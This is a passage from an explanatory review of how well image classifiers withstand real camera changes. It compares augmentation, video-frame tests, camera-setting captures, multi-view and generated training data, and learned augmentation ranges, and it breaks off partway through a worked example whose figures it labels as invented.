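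Larger networks change their labels less often when an image is shifted. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, 89.8% of photographs kept their label under every one-pixel shift with the small version of ConvNeXt and 94.4% with the large one. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests of standard transformers, the worst cyclic shift lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 19.5 points and the larger one's by 11.1.

The effect of more data is harder to isolate. An ordinary vision transformer trained only on ImageNet kept its nearest neighbour for 37.2% of photographs, far below DINOv2's 62.4%, so large-scale training may have helped transformers a great deal. But ConvNeXt-L, also trained only on ImageNet, did at least as well as DINOv2. These models also differ in size and training method, and with 1,000 photographs a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. The comparison does show that training on billions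 of pictures is not enough to make a network ignore a one-pixel shift.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured how much various image distortions reduce multimodal models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It tested 11 open models from four families, and its averages cover the nine that answer without first reasoning at length. On the more visual of its two question sets, flipping the picture vertically lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered accuracy by 6.9. Some of that loss is probably legitimate, because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about left and right or make text hard to read. The strongest rotation lowered accuracy less than the vertical flip did, as did all but three of the 42 distortions applied at full strength.

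Model size made little difference in tests by Saxena and colleagues, who measured the share of 133 distortion settings that lowered a model's accuracy by more than a tenth. That share was 3.8% for Qwen3-VL at both 4 and 30 billion parameters, and 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% for InternVL3.5 at 4, 8 and 14 billion. The differences between families were much larger than those within them, so Qwen3-VL's greater robustness more likely comes from its design or training than from its size.

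## Does the benefit carry over when a real camera moves or changes?

Networks trained with standard augmentation still lose a lot of accuracy when a picture changes in ways that a real camera produces. A typical ImageNet network loses about 15 percentage points when it is scored on its worst frame within a third of a second of video. It's less clear whether the loss would be even larger without augmentation. Most studies test networks that others have already trained, usually with random crops, which can show that augmentation isn't enough but not whether it helps at all. The few studies that train the same network with and without augmentation have mixed results.

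### A third of a second of video

Video is an easy source of real variation. The camera shakes, the object moves and the light changes from one frame to the next, without any editing. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets from videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, the second from YouTube. They picked a random anchor frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side of it.

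Four trained reviewers then compared each neighbour with its anchor. They removed pairs with significant movement, a changed background or a change in blur, and pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They kept about 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 neighbours each. The object and its label stayed the same in these pairs, and the frames look nearly identical to a person.

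The score is worst-case accuracy over the accepted nearby frames, so a group of about 20 frames scores 0 if the classifier gets any one of them wrong. The table shows accuracy on the anchor frame, then on the worst frame.

| Network and training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with JPEG compression added | 68.8% → 53.2% | 62.3% → 45.7% |
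| ResNet-50, then trained on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, then trained on video frames | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |

In their summary, Shankar and colleagues report median losses of 16 and 10 points across all the networks they tested. Their full results give medians of about 17 and 15, so the 10 looks too low.

Training on video raised accuracy a great deal but didn't reliably make the networks steadier from frame to frame. For ImageNet-Vid, the network was trained on every frame of the training videos, which included many real sequences of neighbouring frames. Its accuracy on anchors rose by 13 points, but it still lost 15 points on the worst frame. On YouTube videos, the loss shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points.

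Shankar and colleagues tested whether video compression was responsible for the loss. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes relative to their neighbours, so quality varies from frame to frame. They removed each of the three types of frame in turn and recalculated the loss for their best network. It stayed at 14.4 points without the frames stored whole, and fell to 12.2 points without one of the other types and 10.2 without the other. They conclude that compression isn't a significant cause. The lower figures are consistent with this, because removing frames also gives the network fewer chances to make a mistake, but compression could still have a modest effect.

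The choice of measure matters more. Shankar and colleagues mention a similar study by Gu and colleagues, in which the best classifiers lost only about 3 points on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. That study tested frames at a fixed distance from the anchor and didn't search for the worst one. If each of 20 neighbours independently had a 3% chance of an error, 46% of the groups would contain at least one error. The real losses are much smaller, so the errors must cluster, which means that some videos produce errors in many frames and most produce none. For someone who photographs a plant to identify it, the loss will be closer to the 3%, but for a system that raises an alarm whenever any frame contains a person, it will be closer to the worst case.

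These results don't isolate the effect of camera movement, because the object often moves too. The reviewers also removed pairs in which the viewpoint had changed a lot, so the results concern small real changes, the kind that random shifts and zooms should imitate best. The researchers didn't retrain any network without rotation, zoom or shift augmentation.

### Is the network more robust or just more accurate?

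In the table, the network trained with JPEG compression is more accurate on YouTube frames than the plain one, on both the anchors and the worst frames. But its accuracy falls more from the anchors to the worst frames (16.6 points against 13.2), so comparing only the drops would wrongly suggest that compression made the network worse.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, addressed this problem with two separate measures. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. For networks trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on a new set of photographs very well. The networks lie close to a straight line when each accuracy $p$ is plotted as $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. This line gives $\beta(x)$, the accuracy that a network scoring $x$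 on ImageNet would normally reach on the new photographs.

Effective robustness is how far a network beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Relative robustness is simply the gain over the same network without the special training. If $f'$ is the specially trained version of $f$, then

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)$$

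A method is useful if it raises both effective robustness and accuracy on the changed images. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they scored that much higher than expected for networks with the same accuracy on unchanged images. But that starting accuracy was so low that, among ResNet-50s, they still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than the ordinary network.

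Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test photographs are unmodified, and synthetic if they are altered versions of existing pictures. Of the natural shifts, ObjectNet tests the effect of camera position most directly. It shows objects in varied scenes, with controlled changes of viewpoint and background, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's. Networks consistently do worse on it than on ImageNet. Some of its labels are doubtful, but a separate analysis by Borji found that a substantial drop remained after accounting for them.

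The line fitted the ObjectNet results closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). Networks with very different designs and training recipes did about as well there as their ImageNet accuracy predicted, which counts against the idea that any of the usual recipes had made networks especially good at handling new viewpoints. Augmentation may still help on ObjectNet. If it raises ImageNet accuracy by a few points, ObjectNet accuracy should rise along the same line, and effective robustness would stay at zero. An overall ObjectNet score can't separate the effect of an odd angle from that of an odd background.

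### Do software tests predict real ones?

Altering pictures with software is cheaper than photographing objects from controlled angles. If robustness to software changes predicted robustness to real ones, researchers could test with software alone. Taori and colleagues checked whether it does by correlating the two kinds of effective robustness across networks with special training or extra data. A correlation of 1 means one kind predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other.

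| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frame | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frame | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The corruptions are software changes such as noise, blur, fake fog and compression, and the results are averaged over 38 types. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs, collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's test set. People do about equally well on the two sets, so harder pictures don't explain the networks' lower accuracy on the new one.

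Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness often transfers little or not at all to natural robustness. That is plainly right for ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between networks. It is too pessimistic for video, at least as a claim about whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness.

But the video correlations may come largely from one group of networks. Robustness on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a correlation of 0.80 with robustness to JPEG compression, but −0.61 with robustness to reduced contrast and −0.59 with robustness to fog. A cluster of adversarially trained networks at one end of the graph could produce all these numbers, if such networks are stable from frame to frame but unusually bad at contrast. That is likelier than practice with fog making a network worse at neighbouring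 frames. Taori and colleagues also warn against treating these correlations as causal. Robustness to brightness changes is among the better predictors of robustness on ObjectNet, yet networks trained on brightness changes weren't noticeably more robust on new sets of photographs.

The synthetic tests in this comparison don't include plain rotation, zoom or shift. The poor correlation for ObjectNet is therefore a reason for caution about synthetic tests in general, but it doesn't directly measure the value of geometric ones.

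More varied training data did help fairly consistently. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5 points. These gains are small for so much data. The best case reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing (−0.2 points), so the number of pictures isn't the most important factor. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, from half down to a thirty-second, lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

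These results are from 2020, and some later models are steadier. But DINOv2 was still sensitive to one-pixel shifts in Shifman and Weiss's 2024 tests, so scale hadn't removed the problem by then.

### The same network with and without augmentation

Taori and colleagues list results for several sizes of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, with and without AutoAugment's mix of geometric and colour changes, but they don't discuss the comparison. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for five of these sizes.

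| Network | Without AutoAugment | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 77.9%, −0.24 | 78.7%, −0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 78.9%, −0.39 | 79.8%, +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.2%, −0.48 | 81.1%, +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.2%, −0.64 | 82.6%, +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1%, +0.17 | 83.6%, +0.25 |

All five networks were more accurate on ImageNet when trained with AutoAugment, and they also did slightly better on the new photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. This extra gain averaged about half a point. Any one of the gains could be due to chance, but all five were positive. The networks without AutoAugment presumably still trained on random crops, so the comparison measures the value of adding more alterations to the standard ones. It can't separate the effect of the rotations from that of the colour changes.

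More direct evidence on rotation comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested six ResNet-18s from the laboratory behind Engstrom and colleagues' work on rotation and shift. Judging by their labels, two were trained on random rotations of up to 30° and 40°. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.2 and 0.7 points, compared with −0.1 for the version labelled "standard". But their ImageNet accuracy was 68.9% and 68.4%, against 71.3% for the standard version. The gain in effective robustness is too small to offset this, so they would also have classified fewer ImageNetV2 photographs correctly. A version apparently trained without random crops had the highest effective robustness of the six, at 1.2 points, and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, at 65.4%.

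Wide random rotation therefore seems to have made these networks worse at recognising new photographs taken in the ordinary way, as one would expect if most people hold their cameras roughly level. ImageNetV2 doesn't test the effect on crooked photographs, because nobody tilted the camera for it.

The clearest gains from simple augmentation came on YouTube frames, and from a different kind of alteration, such as added noise or compression. Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on images altered this way with a plain ResNet-50 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust.

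| Added in training | Effective robustness | Gain in accuracy over the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Removing colour | 6.9 | 1.8 |

Training with JPEG compression lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.5 points and raised it on YouTube frames by 6.3. Someone who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have rejected a change that helped a lot on the videos. Taori and colleagues don't settle on a reason. The obvious guess is that YouTube videos are heavily compressed and often grainy, so the training alterations happened to match how the videos were recorded.

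Part of the gain remains when networks are scored on the worst nearby frame. In Shankar and colleagues' results, the network trained with JPEG compression got 45.7% of YouTube groups entirely right, compared with 42.9% for one labelled "regular", presumably the control. A network trained with noise like that caused by low light got 46.4%. These results aren't independent confirmation, because Taori supplied the networks trained on corruptions for that study too. The gains didn't extend to the other video collection, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where training with JPEG compression made almost no difference, training with Gaussian noise slightly lowered accuracy on the worst frame, and training on contrast changes cut it from 52.5% to 23.3%.

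Geometric augmentation helped a lot under real camera movement in a different task, matching points between pictures. Graf and colleagues' network did far worse at this when trained without rotation and shrinking. But that network learned from altered copies of single photographs, so without those alterations it had hardly any examples of movement. An image classifier has thousands of different photographs in each category and could learn much of the same variation from them.

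### One picture under many camera settings

A camera can stay exactly where it is and still produce a very different picture. Three settings control how much light it records:

- The shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor. A long exposure gives a brighter picture but blurs anything that moves.
- The aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wide one lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.
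- The ISO value sets how strongly the camera amplifies what the sensor records. A high value brightens the picture and adds noise.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied these settings with a real camera. In a completely dark room, they displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen and photographed the screen repeatedly. They kept the camera, screen and framing fixed, and changed only the three camera settings and whether two ceiling lamps were on or off. For each of the 1,000 test photographs and each state of the lamps, they took 5 pictures with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for every combination of three shutter speeds, three apertures and three ISO values. This produced 64,000 test pictures, out of 202,000 in the whole collection, called ImageNet-ES.

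The brightest combination of manual settings is about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest, because exposure time varies by a factor of 250, ISO by 64 and aperture by about 10. That is far more than a camera can record in one picture, so some captures come out almost black or almost white, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some have lost essential visual features. An average over all 27 settings is therefore a poor guide to everyday photography. The automatic pictures are a better one, because everyday cameras usually pick a sensible exposure by themselves.

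Photographing a screen also leaves out the effects of these settings that depend on movement or depth. Nothing on the screen moves, so a long exposure can't cause motion blur. The screen is flat, so opening the aperture can't blur the background while the subject stays sharp. The test does cover brightness and sensor noise well.

Lighting is another weak point, because a screen gives off its own light and the lamps only add to it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it uses six kinds of lighting instead of two, and printed pictures, which reflect the room's light as ordinary objects do. Its test set has 192,000 pictures. A print is still flat, so it can't cast a shadow across itself or show a shiny highlight that moves.

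Rotation, zoom and shift don't change how bright a picture is, so there is little reason to expect geometric augmentation to protect against any of this. Baek and colleagues report that even the existing augmentations that do change appearance failed to cover the shifts in ImageNet-ES. Adding real captures to the training, on top of those augmentations, made networks more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C, a standard collection of software-corrupted pictures. This comparison of training with and without real captures shows that the digital augmentations had left something out, but it doesn't show how the networks would have done with no augmentation at all.

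Methods for detecting out-of-distribution images score each picture by how unfamiliar it looks. These scores separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from pure textures quite clearly, but on ImageNet-ES they spread across the whole range between the two. A warning system with a fixed cut-off would reject some pictures that the network can classify and accept others that it can't.

Baek and colleagues found that controlling the camera can be more effective. With well-chosen settings, EfficientNet performed about as well as much heavier transformer models. The best settings for a network weren't necessarily those that look best to people, which is what automatic exposure aims for. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* develops this idea into Lens, a system that adjusts the camera's settings to each scene. This requires control of the camera, which a factory has but a photo-sharing website doesn't.

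### Augmentation that resembles the test

A factory camera that checks products for missing parts always looks at the same thing, but its images change as lamps age and brackets get knocked. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested how well detectors of logical anomalies cope with such changes. A logical anomaly is a product that breaks a rule about its parts, such as a box with two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one. The tests used five kinds of product from MVTec LOCO, the standard dataset for this task.

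They simulated the changes by either darkening test pictures, multiplying every pixel value by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, or shrinking them by 5%, 10% or 15% and filling the border by repeating the edge pixels. Each test picture received one of these six changes or none, chosen at random. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for random guessing.

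Most detectors for this task learn what good products look like and measure how much a new picture differs from that. Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier to tell pictures of good products from edited copies with faults. They used a language model to propose faults for each product and an image editor to add them, and people checked the results before training.

They trained two versions of it. The full version used many random alterations, including darkening and shrinking over the same ranges as the test. The other version was identical except that it left out shrinking and all changes of brightness and contrast.

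| Detector | Unaltered pictures | Mixed changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, full augmentation | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 |
| New classifier, without alterations resembling the test | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 29.6 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 34.1 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 15.3 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 9.7 |

The result would mean little without the second version, because a network trained on pictures darkened by 40% should do well on such pictures whether or not it can handle changes it hasn't seen. The second version hadn't seen the test changes during this training, yet it lost no more accuracy than the first. Training on darkened and shrunken pictures had raised accuracy by 1.7 points on unaltered pictures and 1.6 on altered ones, so here augmentation made the classifier more accurate overall but didn't reduce the accuracy it lost when pictures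 were altered.

Such augmentation may still make a detector steadier. The classifier lost less than a point without it, so there was almost no loss to reduce. The experiment would have been more informative on CSAD or SALAD, which had 30 points to recover, but Efe and Temizel used the released versions of those detectors without retraining them. The gap between the new classifier and the old detectors therefore reflects differences in both design and augmentation.

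The second version still used some augmentation (mirroring, quarter turns, blur, noise and compression), which Efe and Temizel say may have contributed. Their preferred explanation, which they offer only as a possibility, is that the good and faulty pictures in training share the same light and camera position, so darkening a picture affects the evidence for both answers alike. The network also started from DINOv3, a large vision model that had presumably already been trained on many pictures that were dark or showed small objects.

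The older detectors failed in two different ways. Among pictures with the same change, SALAD still ranked faulty products above good ones fairly well, but the change shifted all their scores, so a single alarm threshold no longer worked. This shift accounted for 23.3 of the 34.1 points SALAD lost, and a factory could in principle fix it by setting a separate threshold for each condition. CSAD lost 22.7 of its 29.6 points even among pictures with the same change, so no choice of threshold can recover them.

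Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes of light or camera position. A flat zoom-out matches a change of focal length, apart from the invented border, and comes close to moving the camera back if the product is shallow. It doesn't match the effect of knocking the camera sideways or tilting it. Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 doesn't reproduce the sensor noise or the uneven lighting across the product that dim light would cause.

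## Which kinds of training data come closer to real camera changes?

Rotating, zooming and shifting a flat photograph leaves out parallax, surfaces hidden in the original picture, and the effects of focus and exposure. The usual settings also don't match how often each change occurs in real photographs. Researchers have tried several other kinds of training data, and each supplies some of what is missing.

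| Training data | Parallax | Hidden surfaces | Focus and motion blur | What sets the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur simulated from depth | only within the blur | no | yes | the engineer |
| Several real views of each object | yes | yes | whatever the camera recorded | the people filming |
| Rendered or generated views | yes | reconstructed or invented | usually not | the engineer |
| Flat changes with learned ranges | no | no | no | the labels |
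| Changes learned by a generator | sometimes | invented | sometimes | the generator's training pictures and the engineer |

### Blur that depends on distance

Ordinary blur augmentation softens the whole picture equally. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) instead varies the blur with each pixel's distance from the camera. To imitate a lens focused on something nearby, the software splits the scene into layers by depth, blurs each layer according to its distance from the one in focus, and recombines them.

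To simulate camera shake, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path and combines the views. Near objects therefore blur more than distant ones, as they do when a real camera shakes. But moving the virtual camera also exposes areas missing from the original photograph, so a second program fills them in.

Most photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with a neural network. On indoor scenes with known depth, a model's errors on pictures made from estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on pictures made from true depth. When the estimate is wrong, for example around fur or glass, the software blurs the wrong part of the picture. Refocusing 128 pictures took 0.87 seconds, a modest increase over the 0.54 seconds for flat blur.

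Their training experiments use a network that predicts which way each visible surface faces, not a classifier. The table shows the network's error (lower is better).

| Test pictures | No added corruptions | Flat corruptions in training | Flat and depth-aware corruptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| Depth-aware corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| Refocused with commercial effects software | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
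| Real photographs (error in angle) | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Depth-aware training helped on every set of software-altered pictures, including those made by a different program. On real photographs it did slightly worse than training on flat corruptions alone. Kar and colleagues conclude that the added robustness didn't reduce accuracy on real pictures, and warn that results on this collection can vary because few of its points have known answers. That seems fair, but the method still showed no measured gain on real photographs. It may well help on shaken or badly focused ones, which this collection doesn't test. *Omnidata* (2021) reports a similar result for the same task, with training on depth-aware refocusing alone making networks more robust to both kinds of blur than training on flat blur did.

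### Several real views of one object

Walking around an object with a camera is the most direct way to capture parallax and hidden surfaces. For *MVImgNet*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had about 1,000 people film everyday objects on their phones for around ten seconds each. This produced 6.5 million frames from 219,188 videos in 238 categories.

They then compared training on real views with training on altered copies of one view. They added frames from the videos to ImageNet's photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on each mixture. One mixture included five consecutive frames from each video, and another included five frames spaced further apart. The third included a single frame from each video and four altered copies of it: one with changed colours, one with a grid of patches hidden, one rotated and one with an area erased. They tested all the networks on other frames from the same collection.

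| Training data | Accuracy | Variance of the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 53.1% | 0.207 |
| ImageNet, one frame and four altered copies | 71.5% | 0.105 |
| ImageNet, five frames spaced apart | 77.2% | 0.103 |
| ImageNet, five consecutive frames | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Training on real views instead of altered copies raised accuracy by 5.8 points. This is a substantial gain but much smaller than the 18.4 points gained by adding a single frame of each video with its altered copies, so most of the improvement came from training on the same kind of pictures as the test. The network's confidence varied almost as little after training on altered copies as after training on real views.

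If real frames help by showing new surfaces, I would expect spacing them further apart to help more, but it made no difference. Each video has about 30 frames, so five consecutive frames from a half circle around an object span roughly 25°, which may already be enough. Alternatively, the real frames may have helped because they also varied in light and framing. The altered copies were also a weak stand-in for standard geometric augmentation. They included rotation, but any zoom or shift must have come from the ordinary training procedure.

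Filming introduces biases too. Yu and colleagues told people to avoid blurred frames and to make the object fill more than 15% of the picture, so the collection lacks the shaky and distant views that a classifier may need most. People also capture different angles when they deliberately circle an object than when they take one quick photograph.

Tests on CO3D, another collection of filmed objects, give some idea of how well the training carries over to other videos. On CO3D, a network trained on ImageNet and CO3D got 91.3% right, while one trained on ImageNet and the phone videos got 84.8%. The gap was larger on the phone videos, where the network trained with them got 77.3% and the one trained with CO3D got 57.9%. The researchers didn't test the network trained on altered copies on CO3D, so the 5.8-point advantage of real views might be larger or smaller on someone else's videos. The bigger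 successor to the phone-video collection, *MVImgNet2.0* (2024), focuses on reconstructing objects in 3D and doesn't answer this question.

### Views that no camera took

Rendering can supply new views without more filming. A neural radiance field needs many photographs of a scene and can render only what appears in at least one of them. A generative model can work from a single photograph because it generates whatever the photograph doesn't show. It may therefore add a handle to a mug that has none, or omit a handle that is there.

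The recent tests with real cameras come mostly from robotics, where they measure how often a robot completes a task after someone moves its camera. *ViewPACT* (2026) used four tasks, such as hanging up a mug and opening a laptop, with 100 demonstrations of each and four camera positions absent from training. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 5 of 160 attempts. VISTA, a method that adds generated views of the same demonstrations, raised this to 49. The paper's own method, which also trains the network to work out an object's pose from real and simulated pictures, reached 109.

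*InfiNoVA* (2026) also tested VISTA and found no benefit. Moving the camera cut the success rate of a robot trained on one view from about 65% to 7.5%, and with VISTA it was still 7.5%. The paper's own method for generating views raised it to 40.5%, recovering 57% of the loss.

The two papers used different tasks and camera positions, and both compared a new method with VISTA as a competing method. The gain from generated views evidently depends on the generator and how well it has been adapted to the scene. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a 3D alternative, argues that generated views introduce visual artefacts and often fail when the camera moves far, so researchers tend to test only small movements.

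A classifier would probably gain less than the results for robots suggest, because it only has to name what is in the picture. A robot reaching for a mug also has to convert the mug's position in the picture into a position in the room, so moving the camera can ruin its aim even if it recognises the mug perfectly.

Generated views also have measurable faults. *MVGBench* (2025) compared 12 generators and found a trade-off between picture quality and 3D consistency, which is how well the object's shape matches across views. Most generators performed poorly when the camera angle or lighting changed, and overall performance was worse on real photographs than on synthetic ones. By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Novel View Synthesis for Video Place Recognition* (2026) added 10, 50 or 100 generated views to five collections used for place recognition, and judged the views compatible with the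 real geometry. This is only mild reassurance for classification, because errors that are tolerable in a street scene could change what a small object appears to be.

*Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) treats disagreement between views as a way to detect fake pictures. This suggests a further risk for training. If an engineer generates views only for rare categories, a network could learn to associate the artefacts in those views with those categories. Generating views at the same rate for every category would remove that clue.

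### Learning the range of a transformation

If the main fault of standard augmentation is its settings, a computer might learn better ones. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced a method called Augerino that learns the range together with the network. For rotation, let $r$ be the largest allowed angle. The software draws a random number $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 1 and rotates the picture by $\varepsilon r$. Training then minimises

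$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(\theta; R_{\varepsilon r}(x), y)\big] - \lambda r^2$$

over both the network's numbers $\theta$ and the range $r$. The last term rewards wide ranges, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without it, the network would have little reason to widen the range, because rotated copies don't make the training pictures any easier.

Rotating a handwritten 6 slightly doesn't increase the loss, so the reward increases $r$. Once the rotation makes some 6s look like 9s, their labels no longer fit, the loss rises and $r$ stops growing. In a test with two video-game characters whose labels depended on their orientation, the method correctly found a range of 45° in either direction.

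The method finds the widest range of changes that leaves the labels correct, which isn't necessarily the range that cameras produce. A photograph of velvet keeps its label at any rotation, so the method would learn to rotate it through a full circle even if every photographer held the camera level.

Benton and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Augerino, which learns its augmentation ranges, by averaging the network's predictions for four altered copies of each picture. The usual fixed augmentation reached 92.6%, and no augmentation reached 90.6%. With one copy, Augerino got 92.2%, slightly less than fixed augmentation, so the gain may come more from the averaging than from the learned ranges.

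On ImageNet, which was harder, Bouchacourt and colleagues first let Augerino learn only shifts. Accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 67.2% depending on $\lambda$, although the method's inventors had found that the choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. In the best run, the horizontal range grew to 50% of the image's width and stopped because the researchers had removed the reward for further growth at that point, not because of the labels. A shift range of 30%, set by hand, did about as well, at 67.1%.

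The results got worse when the method also learned zoom. Without averaging at test time, the best accuracy was 64.2%, against 68.0% for learned shifts alone. The method could have kept the better result by setting the zoom to zero, but it did not find that solution. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* found a related weakness in a successor method, which learned the right angle in the video-game test with its own reward term but not with Augerino's. Someone still has to choose the reward term, so learning the range replaces one manual setting with another.

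Augerino also uses the same range for every picture. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) proposes learning a separate range for each category, so that images of velvet could be rotated freely while images of the digit 6 stayed upright.

### Learning the change itself

Another approach learns what the change looks like from examples. In model-based robust training, a generator $G$ takes a clean picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, and produces the same scene under a different condition. The classifier then trains to minimise

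$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z} L(\theta; G(x,z), y)\Big]$$

so it concentrates on the version of each picture that it finds hardest. Finding the exact maximum is impractical. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared three shortcuts: draw one $z$ at random, draw ten and keep the worst, or improve $z$ step by step to raise the loss.

They trained a small network on 19,610 clean pictures of traffic signs and tested it on five strengths of snow and rain. In the heaviest snow, accuracy was below 70% with clean training alone and about 76% with each of the three shortcuts. It was about 55% with AugMix, which mixes several standard alterations of each picture. In the heaviest rain, clean training gave 57.9% and AugMix 29.7%. The step-by-step search gave 62.8% when the generator produced heavy rain in training, and 70.2% when it produced moderate rain. Perhaps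 the generated heavy rain hid too much of the sign for the network to learn from it.

A random draw takes much less computation than the search and did equally well in snow, but about four points worse in rain. The test is narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, with one collection of 32-by-32-pixel signs and two kinds of weather. The weather was also added to the images at five graded strengths, rather than photographed in real storms.

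The same method could learn camera changes, but it would need examples of them. A generator trained on snow cannot produce glare, and a classifier that is robust to the generated version of a change may still fail on the real one.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, use a generator already trained to produce images of a subject such as faces or cats. A second network converts a real photograph into the list of numbers from which the generator would reproduce it. Changing those numbers in a certain direction might turn the head, raise the camera or move the light in the generated image. The researchers report better accuracy and robustness than with conventional augmentation.

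Editing a single photograph with a generator can supply changes of viewpoint, but it may also change the label. Turning a person's head could subtly change the face into someone else's. The method makes this problem worse because it keeps the edited pictures on which the classifier changes its answer. In some of those pictures the person is still the same and the classifier is wrong, so they are useful for training. In others the generator has changed the person, and training on the old name teaches the classifier the wrong name for that face. A generator trained on faces also doesn't help with fire engines, and it may redraw an unusual face as a more typical one.

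### Checking an augmentation policy with paired photographs

Every method fails in its own way, so the safest approach is to measure the changes that matter and test against them. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a company wants an app that identifies hand tools. It has catalogue photographs for training, but its users will take pictures in their workshops.

**Capture pairs.** The company photographs 5,000 tools in catalogue style and asks users to photograph the same tools with their phones. It sets aside 1,000 of the tools for testing and uses phone models for them that don't appear in the training pairs. If it split the data by photograph, the same tool could appear in both the training and test sets, and the network could score well by memorizing the tool's scratches.

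Software can estimate the changes between the two pictures in each training pair by matching points on the tool and finding the rotation, zoom and shift that best map one picture onto the other. Fitting a homography as well accounts for tilt and for flat tools. The remaining displacement is mostly parallax. At the network's input size, it might be 2 pixels for a spanner and 11 for a power drill, in which case flat augmentation would be good enough only for spanners. Unmatched points roughly indicate how much surface was hidden, and the software can compare brightness and sharpness directly.

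Augmentation should supply only the variation that the training photographs lack. If tilt has a standard deviation of 3° in the catalogue and 5° among users, and the two add independently, the software should add

$$\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4°$$

A uniform range of about 7° in either direction has that standard deviation. Drawing from a bell curve would probably match real tilts better.

Every version gets the same number of training steps, the same tuning effort and several random starting points. The computation used to generate views counts towards the total. One version should use standard augmentation with wide ranges, because unrealistic copies can still reduce overfitting. Another should get extra catalogue photographs of new tools, to test whether second views help more than additional data.

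**Test on the tools and phones held back.** The invented results might look like this:

| Training | Catalogue photographs | Users' photographs |
|---|---|---|
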